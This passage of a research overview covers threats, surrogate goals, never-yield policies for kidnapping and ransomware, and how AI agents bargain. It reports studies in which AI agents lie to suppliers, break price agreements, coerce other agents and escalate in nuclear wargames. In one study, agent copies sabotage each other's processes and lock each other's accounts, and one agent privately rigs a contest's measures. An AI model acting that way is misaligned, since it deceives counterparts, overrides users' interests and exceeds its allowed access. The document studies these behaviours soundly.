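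- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This is the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

They took 20 answers for each scenario and compared how often the model gave in to the burning threat with how often the original model had given in to the ordinary one. Their score is the average squared difference between the two rates, so 0.001 means a typical gap of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning came closest, the three-step method was a close second and prompting was far behind. This ranking was the same for all the models.

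They also checked whether the goal affected other behavior. For example, an agent that hates the burning of money might waste its owner's resources campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. They wrote 1,216 test situations in which money might burn without anyone making a threat.

| Method | Match with ordinary threats | Change in the 1,216 situations without threats | Effect on standard tests |
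|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Poor | Just over 5 points if the model reasoned in writing first, over 10 if not | Large drop for Claude 3 Opus, none for GPT-4 |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points | None or very small |
| Three steps | Close second | 1 to 5 points, depending on the model | None or very small |

Claude 3 Opus scored worse on tests of ability mainly because it refused to answer more often. Prompting also made GPT-4 much more likely to refuse to say whether it agreed with statements about values and personality. The three-step method also ran into refusals with GPT-3.5, which translated the threats in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the three-step method overall because it leaves the model's behavior unchanged whenever the first step finds no threat.

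The experiment shows that developers can make a model respond to a harmless threat as it would to a harmful one. It didn't include a threatener who had to choose between the two kinds of threat, and the models could only give in or refuse. If the restaurant owner could also pay for advertisements to counter the rumors, it isn't clear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be.

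The models were also old. Oesterheld and colleagues published the results in April 2026 but did the fine-tuning in April 2024, and the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 dated from November 2023. Newer models follow complicated instructions much better, so a prompt alone may now be more effective. Still, the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote in 2026 that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about this family of ideas, even when given plenty of background material. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a way to test models for such mistakes.

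### Will the threatener believe it?

Alice will threaten to burn money only if she believes that Bob's agent cares. Otherwise she threatens the button, and Bob is no worse off, since his agent responds to that threat as it always did. Bob might be tempted to announce a surrogate goal without installing one, so that he could safely ignore the threats it attracts. Alice will suspect this, which makes honest announcements harder to believe.

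Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies a deeper difficulty, which is proving to others that an agent has a surrogate goal. People usually infer an agent's values from its behavior. An agent that spends money every day on protecting its servers clearly cares about them, but a well-designed surrogate goal has no effect until somebody makes a threat. Bob could have his agent demonstrate its goal by spending money to prevent bonfires of banknotes, but then the goal would no longer be free. Baumann hopes that AI developers can avoid this by building systems whose goals anyone can inspect.

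Bob can also make the harmless threat cheaper for Alice, to compensate her for the risk that the goal isn't real. Suppose she thinks there is a one in five chance that the goal is fake, in which case the agent won't pay. The burning threat then has a 40% chance of success instead of 50%, so she will prefer it to the button only if it costs her less than $250.

Private information creates the same need for a discount. If Alice has secretly found a way to press the button for $300, a threat to burn $490 won't tempt her, but a threat to burn $250 will. But anyone can use the discount. An extortionist who believes in the goal and has to burn only $250 needs a one in five chance of payment to make a profit, rather than one in three. Bob has to put up with more threats to be surer of redirecting each one.

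Baumann therefore thinks a surrogate goal should leave threats about as attractive as they were. If it made them less attractive, threateners might punish people for adopting such goals by targeting what those people really care about.

### Agreeing to settle it on paper

Two sides can avoid some of these problems by agreeing on a procedure whose results anyone can check. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with another game of Chicken. If both drivers, Alice and Bob, swerve, each gets 3. If only one goes straight, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both go straight, each loses 9. Each may expect to get 5, so neither will accept a coin toss. Bob can also concede outright, which gives Alice 8 and Bob 0, but he would never choose to.

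Before the race, they sign a contract. Each will write "straight" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and the contract sets the outcome for each combination. If only one writes "straight", Bob concedes and Alice pays him enough that whoever wrote "straight" ends up with 5 and the other with 3. If both write "swerve", Bob concedes and they get 4 each. If both write "straight", they actually crash only 5 times in 12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average loss of 2.

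Every payoff in the paper version is half the original plus 2.5. The drivers face the same strategic choice as before, so each should write down what they would have done on the road. Whatever they write, neither does worse than on the road and at least one does better. They don't have to agree on what is fair or on who would have swerved. The contract is a safe Pareto improvement, an arrangement that leaves everyone at least as well off however they would otherwise have bargained. An ideal surrogate goal would also be a safe Pareto improvement.

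Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several such schemes on randomly generated games and found that allowing payments between the players made improvements larger and much more common. If the players can also sell bets on the result to outsiders, an improvement exists in nearly every game where the players' interests aren't strictly opposed.

However, somebody has to enforce the contract, and both sides have to sign it before the dispute reaches a crisis. Arden and Boyle could sign an enforceable contract under a shared legal system, but an anonymous extortionist probably wouldn't. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that developers could also rule out such arrangements by accident. For example, an AI that is forbidden to change its values without human approval can't adopt a surrogate goal in an emergency if it can't reach a human.

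## Has refusing to pay deterred kidnappers and ransomware gangs?

Surrogate goals and contracts only help against a threatener who will go along with them, and kidnappers and ransomware gangs rarely will. Their targets can usually only pay or refuse. A few governments say they always refuse, and a growing share of companies do refuse, so there is some evidence of what a never-yield rule achieves. This evidence is hard to interpret because hardly anyone has kept the rule strictly.

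### What the United States refuses to do

In March 1973, members of the Palestinian group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum, Sudan. One of their demands was the release of Sirhan Sirhan, who had killed Senator Robert Kennedy. President Nixon told a press conference that the US government would not give in to blackmail. Hours after hearing the news, the gunmen killed two Americans and a Belgian.

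The US policy of making no concessions to terrorists holding hostages grew out of Nixon's answer to a reporter. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) reviews the policy's results for RAND. Officials now defend the policy mainly as a deterrent, but its original purpose was to stop countries where kidnappings took place from leaving the problem to Washington.

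The policy binds only the government. Families and employers may pay, and in 2015 President Obama confirmed that the government would not prosecute families for it. Other governments have released prisoners to get Americans back. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration broke the policy by secretly selling weapons to Iran in the hope that Iran would get hostages in Lebanon released. Some were released, but the kidnappers took others, so they still had hostages to trade.

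A kidnapper who understands American policy may therefore still expect somebody to pay. Other kidnappers don't know about the policy. Between 1970 and 2016, kidnappers took 356 Americans, and in 18 cases the kidnappers were remote tribal groups or individuals, some of them mentally ill. Some terrorists don't believe the policy and assume every rescue is a disguised payment.

Jenkins thinks refusing to pay fails to deter mainly because kidnappers often don't care whether a government pays. Unknown kidnappers took 118 of the 356, and most of these seem to have been criminals who didn't care whether the ransom came from Washington or from an employer. Terrorists may want publicity, a human shield against bombing, or an excuse to kill a hostage and blame a government for it. Refusal can't deter terrorists with these aims, because they get what they want anyway.

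### Do kidnappers avoid countries that refuse?

The best statistical case for refusing comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They compared three groups of countries: the United States and the United Kingdom, which say they never pay; the European Union without the United Kingdom; and ten countries whose governments reportedly do pay, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Their model treats kidnappings as random events with an underlying rate, and estimates when that rate changed and how much past concessions to kidnappers added to it.

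They found that such successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more from 1978 to 2013. The 87% figure estimates the increase that the United States and the United Kingdom avoided by refusing to make concessions.

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, finding no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. It uses public information on 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001. Americans were the largest group, at 225, ahead of 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. A 2015 West Point study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, which Jenkins summarizes, also found little sign that jihadist groups chose victims by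 nationality.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. New America's totals don't show how many Americans kidnappers would have taken if Washington had paid. The United States could top the list because it has more citizens abroad, or more enemies, and still have fewer hostages than it would have had under another policy. Brandt and colleagues try to estimate that number from thin data. Kidnappers took only about eight Americans a year on average, and a single incident can distort a country's total. Two incidents accounted for 77 of the Turkish hostages in the West Point data.

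It is also unclear how often kidnappers know whom they are taking. In war zones they often seize whoever is available, or buy captives from criminal gangs. Al-Qaeda's affiliates did much of their kidnapping in former French colonies in North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. If those groups became more active for other reasons, kidnappings of Europeans would have risen there even if no one had paid.

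In an interview broadcast by WRVO (2014), the reporter Rukmini Callimachi said that fewer than 6% of the 53 known hostages taken by al-Qaeda's direct affiliates over five years were American, and she thought the US no-ransom policy had protected Americans. Similarly, in New America's database, Americans were 8 of the 130 Westerners (6%) taken by al-Qaeda and its affiliates, compared with 19% of all hostages. Groups that kidnapped for ransom may well have avoided Americans, but geography could also explain these numbers.

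The biggest problem is that governments hide their ransom payments, so nobody has a reliable record of who paid. In the figures that Brandt and colleagues use, about 11% of American and British cases from 2001 to 2013 ended in a concession, compared with 24% for the ten paying countries. Before 2001, 23% of American cases ended in a concession, slightly more than in the paying countries, partly because other governments made concessions to free Americans. The study therefore compares countries that sometimes concede with countries that concede about twice as often, so it provides little evidence about the effect of never conceding.

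Jenkins finds better evidence that paying encourages kidnapping than that refusing prevents it, though he admits the evidence is weak. In Brazil, guerrillas who kidnapped the American ambassador in 1969 got 15 prisoners released. The following year they got 40 released for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. In Argentina the government refused to deal, so the guerrillas kidnapped company executives instead. Companies paid, and demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. When foreign firms withdrew their expatriate managers, the kidnappers took local employees.

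By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had fallen in Brazil, where the government made concessions, in Uruguay, where it refused, and in Argentina, where it refused but companies paid. All three governments had crushed the guerrillas, often with great brutality. Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers matters more than any policy on concessions. In the United States, families routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, often with help from the Federal Bureau of Investigation, but kidnapping for ransom is uncommon because the police usually catch the kidnappers. If a target can count on the police to do this, paying once won't necessarily invite many more demands.

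### What refusing costs the hostages

Refusal seems to have a much clearer effect on what happens after a kidnapping. According to New America, jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from EU countries other than Britain, but only 25% of the Americans and 33% of the Britons. Islamic State released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria and none of the four Americans. The West Point study found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Western ones.

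Hatred of the United States probably explains part of the gap, since jihadists might have killed many Americans even if Washington had offered money. France is a useful comparison because its policy changed. In 2010, after a failed attempt to rescue the aid worker Michel Germaneau, President Sarkozy decided to pay less and attempt more rescues. Of the 16 French hostage deaths in New America's data, 12 came after that attempt. But some of those hostages died in rescue attempts or in reprisals for them, and France still paid some ransoms, so refusing to pay can't explain all the deaths.

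A rough calculation, found in neither study, compares the two effects. Suppose jihadists take 100 citizens of a country that refuses to pay, and 75 are never freed, as with the Americans. If paying raised kidnappings by 87%, they would take 187. If they then freed 81% of those, about 36 would never come home. The country would therefore lose fewer people by paying, even on the estimate most favorable to refusing. In the earlier example, Bob did better by refusing because it cut the demands on him from 20 to two, whereas refusing here cuts kidnappings by less than half.

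The calculation favors paying because it assumes a ransom would buy an American the same treatment as a Spaniard, which might not be true. Paying would save lives only if it raised the share of Americans freed from 25% to more than 60%. The calculation also leaves out the suffering of 87 extra captives and the harm done with the money. Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of AK-47s it would buy. Still, a government that adopts a never-yield rule to protect its citizens from kidnapping should expect those who are kidnapped to suffer heavily for it, and it can't be very sure how many others the rule protects.

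### Italy takes the decision away from the family

The American policy leaves families free to pay. Italy tried to prevent such payments with a law of March 1991, which required the authorities to freeze the assets of a kidnap victim and close relatives. Previously, the authorities had decided case by case whether to do so. The law also restricted insurance against kidnapping. Because it was public and applied to everyone, kidnappers could easily learn about it.

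Kidnapping for ransom almost disappeared in Italy, but most of the fall came before the 1991 law. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, a study of the Calabrian mafia, count 511 kidnappings nationwide between 1974 and 1984, or 46 a year. There were about ten a year between 1985 and 1994, and very few afterwards. Barbieri and Mete call the law a weak explanation and give more weight to police action and to politicians' fear of losing votes as television made the victims famous. At Luino, for example, the security forces killed four would-be kidnappers before they could act.

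Barbieri and Mete also think it highly likely that ransoms were still paid after 1991, and that some of the money came from the state through intermediaries. Relatives who can't reach their own money have a strong reason to look for it elsewhere. Sardinian kidnappers held the businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini for 237 days and cut off part of both his ears. The Independent's *Hostage freed* reported that they collected five billion lire despite the law.

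The law may have shortened kidnappings. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) studied 134 kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010. In its model, the family can raise a little more money each day, and the kidnapper weighs that gain against the cost of guarding the hostage and the risk that the hostage will escape or die or that the police will come. If the ransom grows more slowly, the kidnapper gains less by waiting and should settle sooner. Kidnappings were significantly shorter after the law.

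However, they left out the 28 cases in which the victim died, so the remaining cases can't show whether kidnappers killed their hostages when they couldn't get paid. In the encyclopedia entry *Ransom Kidnapping*, Detotto (2015) accepts that limiting a family's ability to pay reduces the number of kidnappings, but warns that it may affect deaths and the length of captivity. Neither work establishes whether the Italian law saved lives.

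### Ransomware gangs get paid less often and attack more

Ransomware is software that scrambles a victim's files so that criminals can sell the victim the key. Gangs now often copy the files as well, or instead, and threaten to publish them. Unlike the American government, most companies have no announced policy on paying ransoms. Each company decides whether to pay when it is attacked, and gangs can only estimate how often victims in general will pay.

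Two companies publish regular estimates of ransomware payments. Coveware, owned by the software company Veeam, handles extortion cases for victims and reports how many of its own clients pay. Chainalysis traces cryptocurrency payments. The Chainalysis figures below come from Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

| Year | Share of Coveware's clients who paid | Share of victims who paid, by Chainalysis's estimate |
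|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 41% | 79% |
| 2023 | 37% | 72% |
| 2024 | 30% | 64% |
| 2025 | 24% | 29% |

The two disagree widely about the level before 2025, but both show a steep fall. Coveware's figure was about 77% in 2019. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) puts it at 19% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record, and at 15% for clients who had only had data stolen. Coveware's cases are not a representative sample, since they include only firms that sought its help.

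Refusing to pay does not appear to have deterred ransomware gangs. Claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025, according to the Chainalysis report described in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Chainalysis traced about $820 million in payments that year. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* calls this an 8% drop, but that compares a first count for 2025 with a revised one for 2024. The first count for 2024 was $813 million, later revised to $892 million, and Chainalysis expects the 2025 figure to reach about $900 million. So total income barely changed, while gangs collected about a third less per claimed attack.

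Gangs can still profit when most victims refuse, because attacks are cheap compared with what the others pay. The average payment by Coveware's clients in the second quarter of 2026 was $1.88 million. At a payment rate of 19%, that is about $357,000 per victim, including those who refused. At a hypothetical cost of $20,000 per break-in, a gang would cover its costs if just over one victim in a hundred paid the average.

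Carrying out the threat also takes almost no effort, since the gang only has to publish the files. Alice's threats became harder to deter as she had less to lose by making them, and the same is true of ransomware gangs. Refusal by four out of five victims may still be far too little to deter them.

Average payments are also unstable. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025* reports an average of roughly $377,000 for that quarter, a fifth of the figure for spring 2026. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) attributes the jump to a few very large payments. One gang, Silent Ransom, targeted prominent law firms and threatened to publish clients' confidential records, sometimes sending people into the firms' offices disguised as computer support staff. While the average rose, the median payment halved to $150,000.

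Ransomware gangs seem to be splitting into two types. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes some that attack many mid-sized firms with modest demands, and others that spend heavily to break into a few big ones. Akira, one of the first type, gets paid more often than average. This matches the tradeoff Alice faced when she chose how much to demand. The split also suggests that as some victims refuse, gangs look for victims or threats that still produce money, although we can't tell from Coveware's figures whether refusal caused the change.

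North Carolina and Florida forbid their public bodies to pay ransoms, and in July 2025 the British government said it would extend a similar ban to public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. These bans are close to a never-yield rule, because legislatures adopt and publish them before any attack. But they cover only some targets, and a gang that breaks in wherever it finds a weak password may not learn that its victim is a town council until after the attack. Comparing the number of attacks before and after a ban would reveal little about whether it deterred gangs, because attacks have been rising elsewhere too. A useful test would compare attacks on public bodies under a ban with attacks on similar ones that are still allowed to pay.

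### Why each victim may pay anyway

In 2023, gangs attacked two large casino companies within days of each other. One reportedly paid $15 million, while the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million during ten days of disruption. Veeam reports that executives still cite the comparison as a reason to pay. The comparison is weak evidence, since the two companies may have suffered different damage, but the executives' reasoning makes sense for a single victim.

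Paying makes less sense for potential victims as a group. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes measures against extortion as a public good, meaning something that benefits people whether or not they contribute to it. As an invented example, suppose a thousand similar firms are potential targets. Refusing a ransom costs a victim $500,000 more than paying, but it also discourages gangs enough to save every firm, including the victim, $2,000 in future attacks. Each refusal leaves the thousand firms $1.5 million better off in total but the victim $498,000 worse off, so the victim pays and hopes that others refuse, which is known as the free-rider problem.

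All thousand firms could do better by agreeing in advance that none will pay, since nobody yet knows who the victims will be. Once an attack happens, the victim wants an exception. RUSI's *The Policy Works Until it Gets Personal* found this pattern in public opinion about kidnapping. Among Britons, 55% said paying an Islamist terrorist group to free a hostage should be illegal, and 17% said it should not. Most other countries in the survey leaned the same way, but the balance reversed when respondents were asked whether they would pay to free a relative.

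Paying can also directly harm other targets. Detotto and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Brandt and Sandler that estimated each concession to kidnappers leads to two or three more abductions. It also found that a concession by one target makes other targets' promises to refuse less believable. If kidnappers can't tell nationalities apart, a country that refuses is in the same position as the firm that refuses, because its own hostages suffer the consequences while travelers from every country share the benefit.

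Making extortion harder is a public good that not everyone wants. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that the average agent has an interest in it only while unsure whether it will be making threats or receiving them. Agents that expect to profit from threats will not help, and the most vulnerable agents have the most reason to.

When a gang threatens many targets at once, each may also refuse in the hope that another will pay for all of them. In June 2026, a group called Icarus stole data belonging to many customers of Klue, a company that sells market intelligence. Somebody reportedly paid Icarus to delete the data, but a different criminal group had samples of it and threatened the customers again.

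That case may help to explain why fewer ransomware victims pay. When British police and their partners raided the LockBit gang in 2024, they found data that it had promised to delete in return for ransoms. A victim who buys the key to scrambled files can test it immediately, but nobody can check that a thief has deleted every copy of stolen data. Firms with good backups don't need the key. Many of the victims who refuse to pay may therefore be protecting themselves rather than other firms. If gangs found a way to prove deletion, some of these firms would probably start paying again.

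### What would change if the target were an AI agent?

Selling the same agent to many firms could reduce the free-rider problem. Suppose a vendor supplies an agent to 600 of the thousand firms and builds a never-yield rule into it. Each refusal still costs one customer $500,000, but it saves the vendor's customers $1.2 million in total. At these figures, any vendor with more than 250 customers has a reason to build in the rule if it cares about their combined losses. It could charge every customer a fee and use it to compensate those who lose money by refusing.

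Customers would want the rule and a way to override it, like people who would ban ransoms for everyone but their own families. A vendor that sold an override would be offering something close to the American policy, in which the government refuses to pay but somebody else does. If Boyle's agent never yields but Boyle's chief executive can transfer the money, Arden will threaten the chief executive instead. Guerrillas in Argentina adapted similarly when the government stopped dealing with them but companies didn't. The rule would deter Arden only if it covered everyone who could pay on Boyle's behalf, which would make it much harder to adopt.

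Attackers could learn an AI agent's rule about threats more easily than kidnappers can learn what a hostage's government will do. A kidnapper may learn a captive's nationality only after the capture, and can't see a ministry's secret decisions. An agent could state its rule in its first message, and its vendor could let others inspect the agent's code or test a copy. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions an argument that when only one side can predict the other, the predictable side may have the advantage, because the other side can see its commitments and has to adapt to them. An agent with open code facing a secretive gang would be in that position if the gang checked the code before attacking.

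A rule against paying often won't deter ransomware gangs. Much ransomware targets whichever systems are poorly protected, and AI agents that search for victims automatically would make each attempt even easier. By the time such an attacker reads its target's rule, it has already broken in and can publish the files with no extra effort. Refusing would then protect the target only if attackers used what they learned to choose their next victims and could distinguish the vendor's agents from others that make the same promise and don't keep it.

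A general policy of refusing is also more attractive when several extortionists threaten the same target at once, because the target can't satisfy them all and paying one doesn't stop the others. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that they might try to outbid each other with larger threats. Refusing still leaves the target exposed to whatever the attackers can do. With ransomware, that mostly means lost files and leaked data. The target can limit that damage in advance by keeping good backups and reducing how much sensitive data it stores, but no comparable precaution protects a hostage.

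## How do AI agents fare today against threats and hard bargaining?

An attacker can test a copy of an AI agent before threatening it. Since 2025, researchers have tested agents in scheduling disputes, repeated games, and simulated businesses and nuclear crises. Few of these agents were told how to respond to threats, so the results mostly show how language models behave by default and what they lose by it.

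### Giving way

Some of the clearest losses from giving way involved no threat. In Project Vend, a 2025 trial, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office, and customers talked it into trades that lost money. Andon Labs, which worked on the trial with Anthropic, then put vending machines in other offices. Its *Safety Report August 2025* describes seven machines whose agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers and take customers' requests by chat. Briefly's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* recounts a later test with Wall Street Journal journalists. The shop's agent started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and went broke, although a second agent acted as its chief executive.

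A never-yield rule would not have helped the office shop, because its customers made polite requests rather than threats. An agent that gives things away to anyone who asks nicely needs a firmer sense of what its goods are worth.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested threats between two agents that had to agree on a meeting time for their users. One agent had instructions to win its user's preferred slot by persuasion, deception or coercion, and for coercion it also had tools that could harm the other side. Six models played the influencing agent against three targets (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini), with 100 runs for each pairing and method. An agent that negotiated fairly got its preferred slot in 2.7% of runs.

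| Method | Got the preferred slot | No meeting at all |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deception | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coercion | 53.5% | 44.7% |

An agent pressing for its preferred slot scores 1 if it gets it, 0.5 for an acceptable slot, and 0 for a bad slot or no meeting. If fair negotiation would have produced an acceptable slot, an agent that holds out gains half a point when the target gives way and loses half a point when the talks collapse. Coercion therefore raises the agent's average score only if the target gives way more than half the time, and these targets did so just often enough. The coercion talks were limited to eight turns instead of 12, so some that failed might have reached a deal with more time.

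Most of the negotiations that collapsed had Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target. It tended to offer a compromise slot rather than concede, while the other agent tended to insist on its full demand. Threatening it was therefore a poor strategy, but its own user also ended up without a meeting. The scores cover only the agent making the threat, so they don't measure whether the target's user would have preferred the bad slot to no meeting.

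Deception worked better than coercion, and a never-yield rule doesn't protect against deception. In separate tests, lies also influenced the target's reviews of requests more than threats did.

Models differed greatly in their willingness to threaten. When Smith and colleagues told them to coerce a reviewer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every run, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 95% of the time. Results were similar without such an instruction in Compassion in Machine Learning's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management*, where Anthropic's models did not escalate to threats when they managed a subordinate agent that refused a task.

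An AI agent can be pleasant without giving way. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) analyzes a competition between negotiating agents whose prompts were written by people. The researchers scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth was associated with success, while dominance was not significantly related to several of the outcomes. The link between warmth and success may not be causal, because people who write warm prompts may also write better ones in other ways. Still, it fits a finding in Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) that how often a model cooperates has little to do with how large a share it demands when dividing a sum.

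### Rivals in a simulated market

Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents from different developers manage competing vending machines for a simulated year. The agents can email, trade with and pay each other, and each tries to finish with the largest bank balance. TechFeed reports that in the July 2026 round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

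All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. If shoppers always bought from the cheapest machine, the one-cent cut would have reduced Sol's margin per bottle by 1.5% and won it every customer from rivals still charging $2.15.

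Cutting its own price would have been a sufficient response, and a never-retaliate rule with a sensible baseline allows that. It would also have been better for the customers, whom the original deal harmed.

Vending Times reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in that round, Sol two and Kimi one. Kimi broke the fewest and finished last, but Sol broke far fewer than Opus and beat it. Three agents in one round are too few to show how much an agent loses by being honest.

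Comparing successive models doesn't settle whether hard tactics raise earnings either. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that had dropped its predecessors' deceptive and power-seeking tactics and earned less. But it also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a separate test of spatial reasoning, so the change in tactics may not explain the lower earnings. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes its successor returning to hard tactics, lying to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer and planning to turn a rival into a dependent wholesale customer whose prices it could dictate.

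But an honest agent has also won. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics against Claude Opus 4.7, which lied to suppliers and refused refunds. The report relies on a post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold the same product. When they had a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they watched each other's public listings and matched prices to the penny. A seller gains nothing by undercutting if rivals match every price cut at once, so price matching is a mild response that can protect a seller from someone like Sol, but it can also keep prices high for buyers.

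### Threats in a simulated nuclear crisis

The agents in simulated wars were much less willing to give way. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced what they meant to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a side's action with a more violent one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

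Payne counted 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. When a side used nuclear weapons, the opponent de-escalated less than one time in five.

No model chose any of the eight available concessions in any game, even the minimal one, even when it was losing badly. The furthest any model de-escalated was to return to the starting positions, a move that made up 6.9% of all actions taken. So all three models behaved as though they had a never-yield rule, and they kept threatening opponents who behaved the same way.

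The agents differed in whether they retaliated, and for GPT-5.2 that depended on whether the game had a deadline. Twelve of the 21 games had one, and the rest were open-ended.

| Model | Open-ended games, won–lost | Deadline games, won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 came close to following a never-retaliate rule. It made 241 of the 285 threats but seldom backed them up, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. It lost every game against another model even though it had the larger nuclear force. The other side took its territory without GPT-5.2 ever handing any over under threat. This is the clearest loss from failing to retaliate in any of these experiments. The thief in the earlier example would do the same to Bob if he never yielded and never hit back.

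Restraint was much less of a disadvantage against an equally restrained opponent. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without either using a nuclear weapon, and the loser finished less than half a point behind on a scale where five points is a knockout. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4, both quick to retaliate, reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and their game ended by the seventh. Each believed the other's threats and responded by escalating.

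GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it faced a deadline. In one game it held back for 18 turns, and then, about to lose, chose a large nuclear campaign that the accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini had decided that GPT-5.2 was bluffing. An attacker could make the same mistake by provoking a copy of an agent in private to see whether it retaliates, if the private test had no deadline and the real dispute did.

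Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the rest of the scenario, because each scenario was run only with a deadline or only without one. Each pairing of models played only a few games, so chance could have strongly affected the results. Victory depends on territory, so a model can use nuclear weapons and still win, which makes retaliation look better than it would to people living there. Newer versions have since replaced all three models.

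Models also escalated in earlier wargames. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes one from 2024 with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and a larger one from 2025. Payne's main advance over them is a longer game in which opponents can build reputations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

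### Attacking by mistake

The simulation built an accident into most of Payne's games, but Anthropic's researchers found agents that turned hostile without one. They told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one shared program, each in a different programming language. No copy knew the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose and began shutting down each other's processes and locking each other's accounts.

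Each model went through 120 four-hour runs of this setup, which ended in one of four ways: one agent won by force, usually by locking the others out; all but one gave up; the agents agreed on a truce; or they were still fighting when time ran out. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although in some of those runs an agent had first locked the others out and then relented.

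Nobody had set out to attack anyone, so the sabotage had no aggressor to deter and did only harm. Boyle's agent made the same mistake when it blamed Arden for ordinary server failures, but in this case both sides made it and retaliated against each other.

A never-retaliate rule might have prevented some of this, but only if the agent recognized what it was doing as retaliation. An agent that saw a rival's process as a technical fault could shut it down and believe it had kept the rule. If the rival keeps fighting, the rule also leads to the ending where one side gives up and the other keeps the whole program. Anthropic counted the endings but did not measure how each one affected the users, so it is hard to say how much worse a long fight was than giving up early.

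The truces began when agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They apologized, removed the harmful code and asked for a human to decide. Some copies of Mythos 5 went further and held a contest in which the fastest version of the program would win and the losers would withdraw, much like a contract two drivers could sign before a game of Chicken. The contest wasn't quite neutral, because one agent privately looked for performance measures that would seem fair but favor its own version. The losers kept their word, abandoning what their users had asked for.

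Retaliation does less harm when only a real provocation can trigger it. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, had four agents share a resource such as a fishing ground for up to 12 rounds. When all four were copies of GPT-4.1 mini and cooperated, the fish lasted all 12 rounds and each agent caught 120 units on average. The researchers then made one of the four uncooperative in one of six ways, including greed, threats and punishment. On average across the six, the fish lasted about five rounds and each agent caught about 48 units.

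Groups with a greedy agent collapsed fastest, followed by those with a threatening agent. Groups with a punishing agent lasted longest, because it acted only when another agent broke the fishing rules. The comparison makes punishment look slightly better than it is, since a punisher among cooperative agents rarely has anyone to punish. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, every agent thought it had good reason to punish.

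### Forgiving, punishing or submitting

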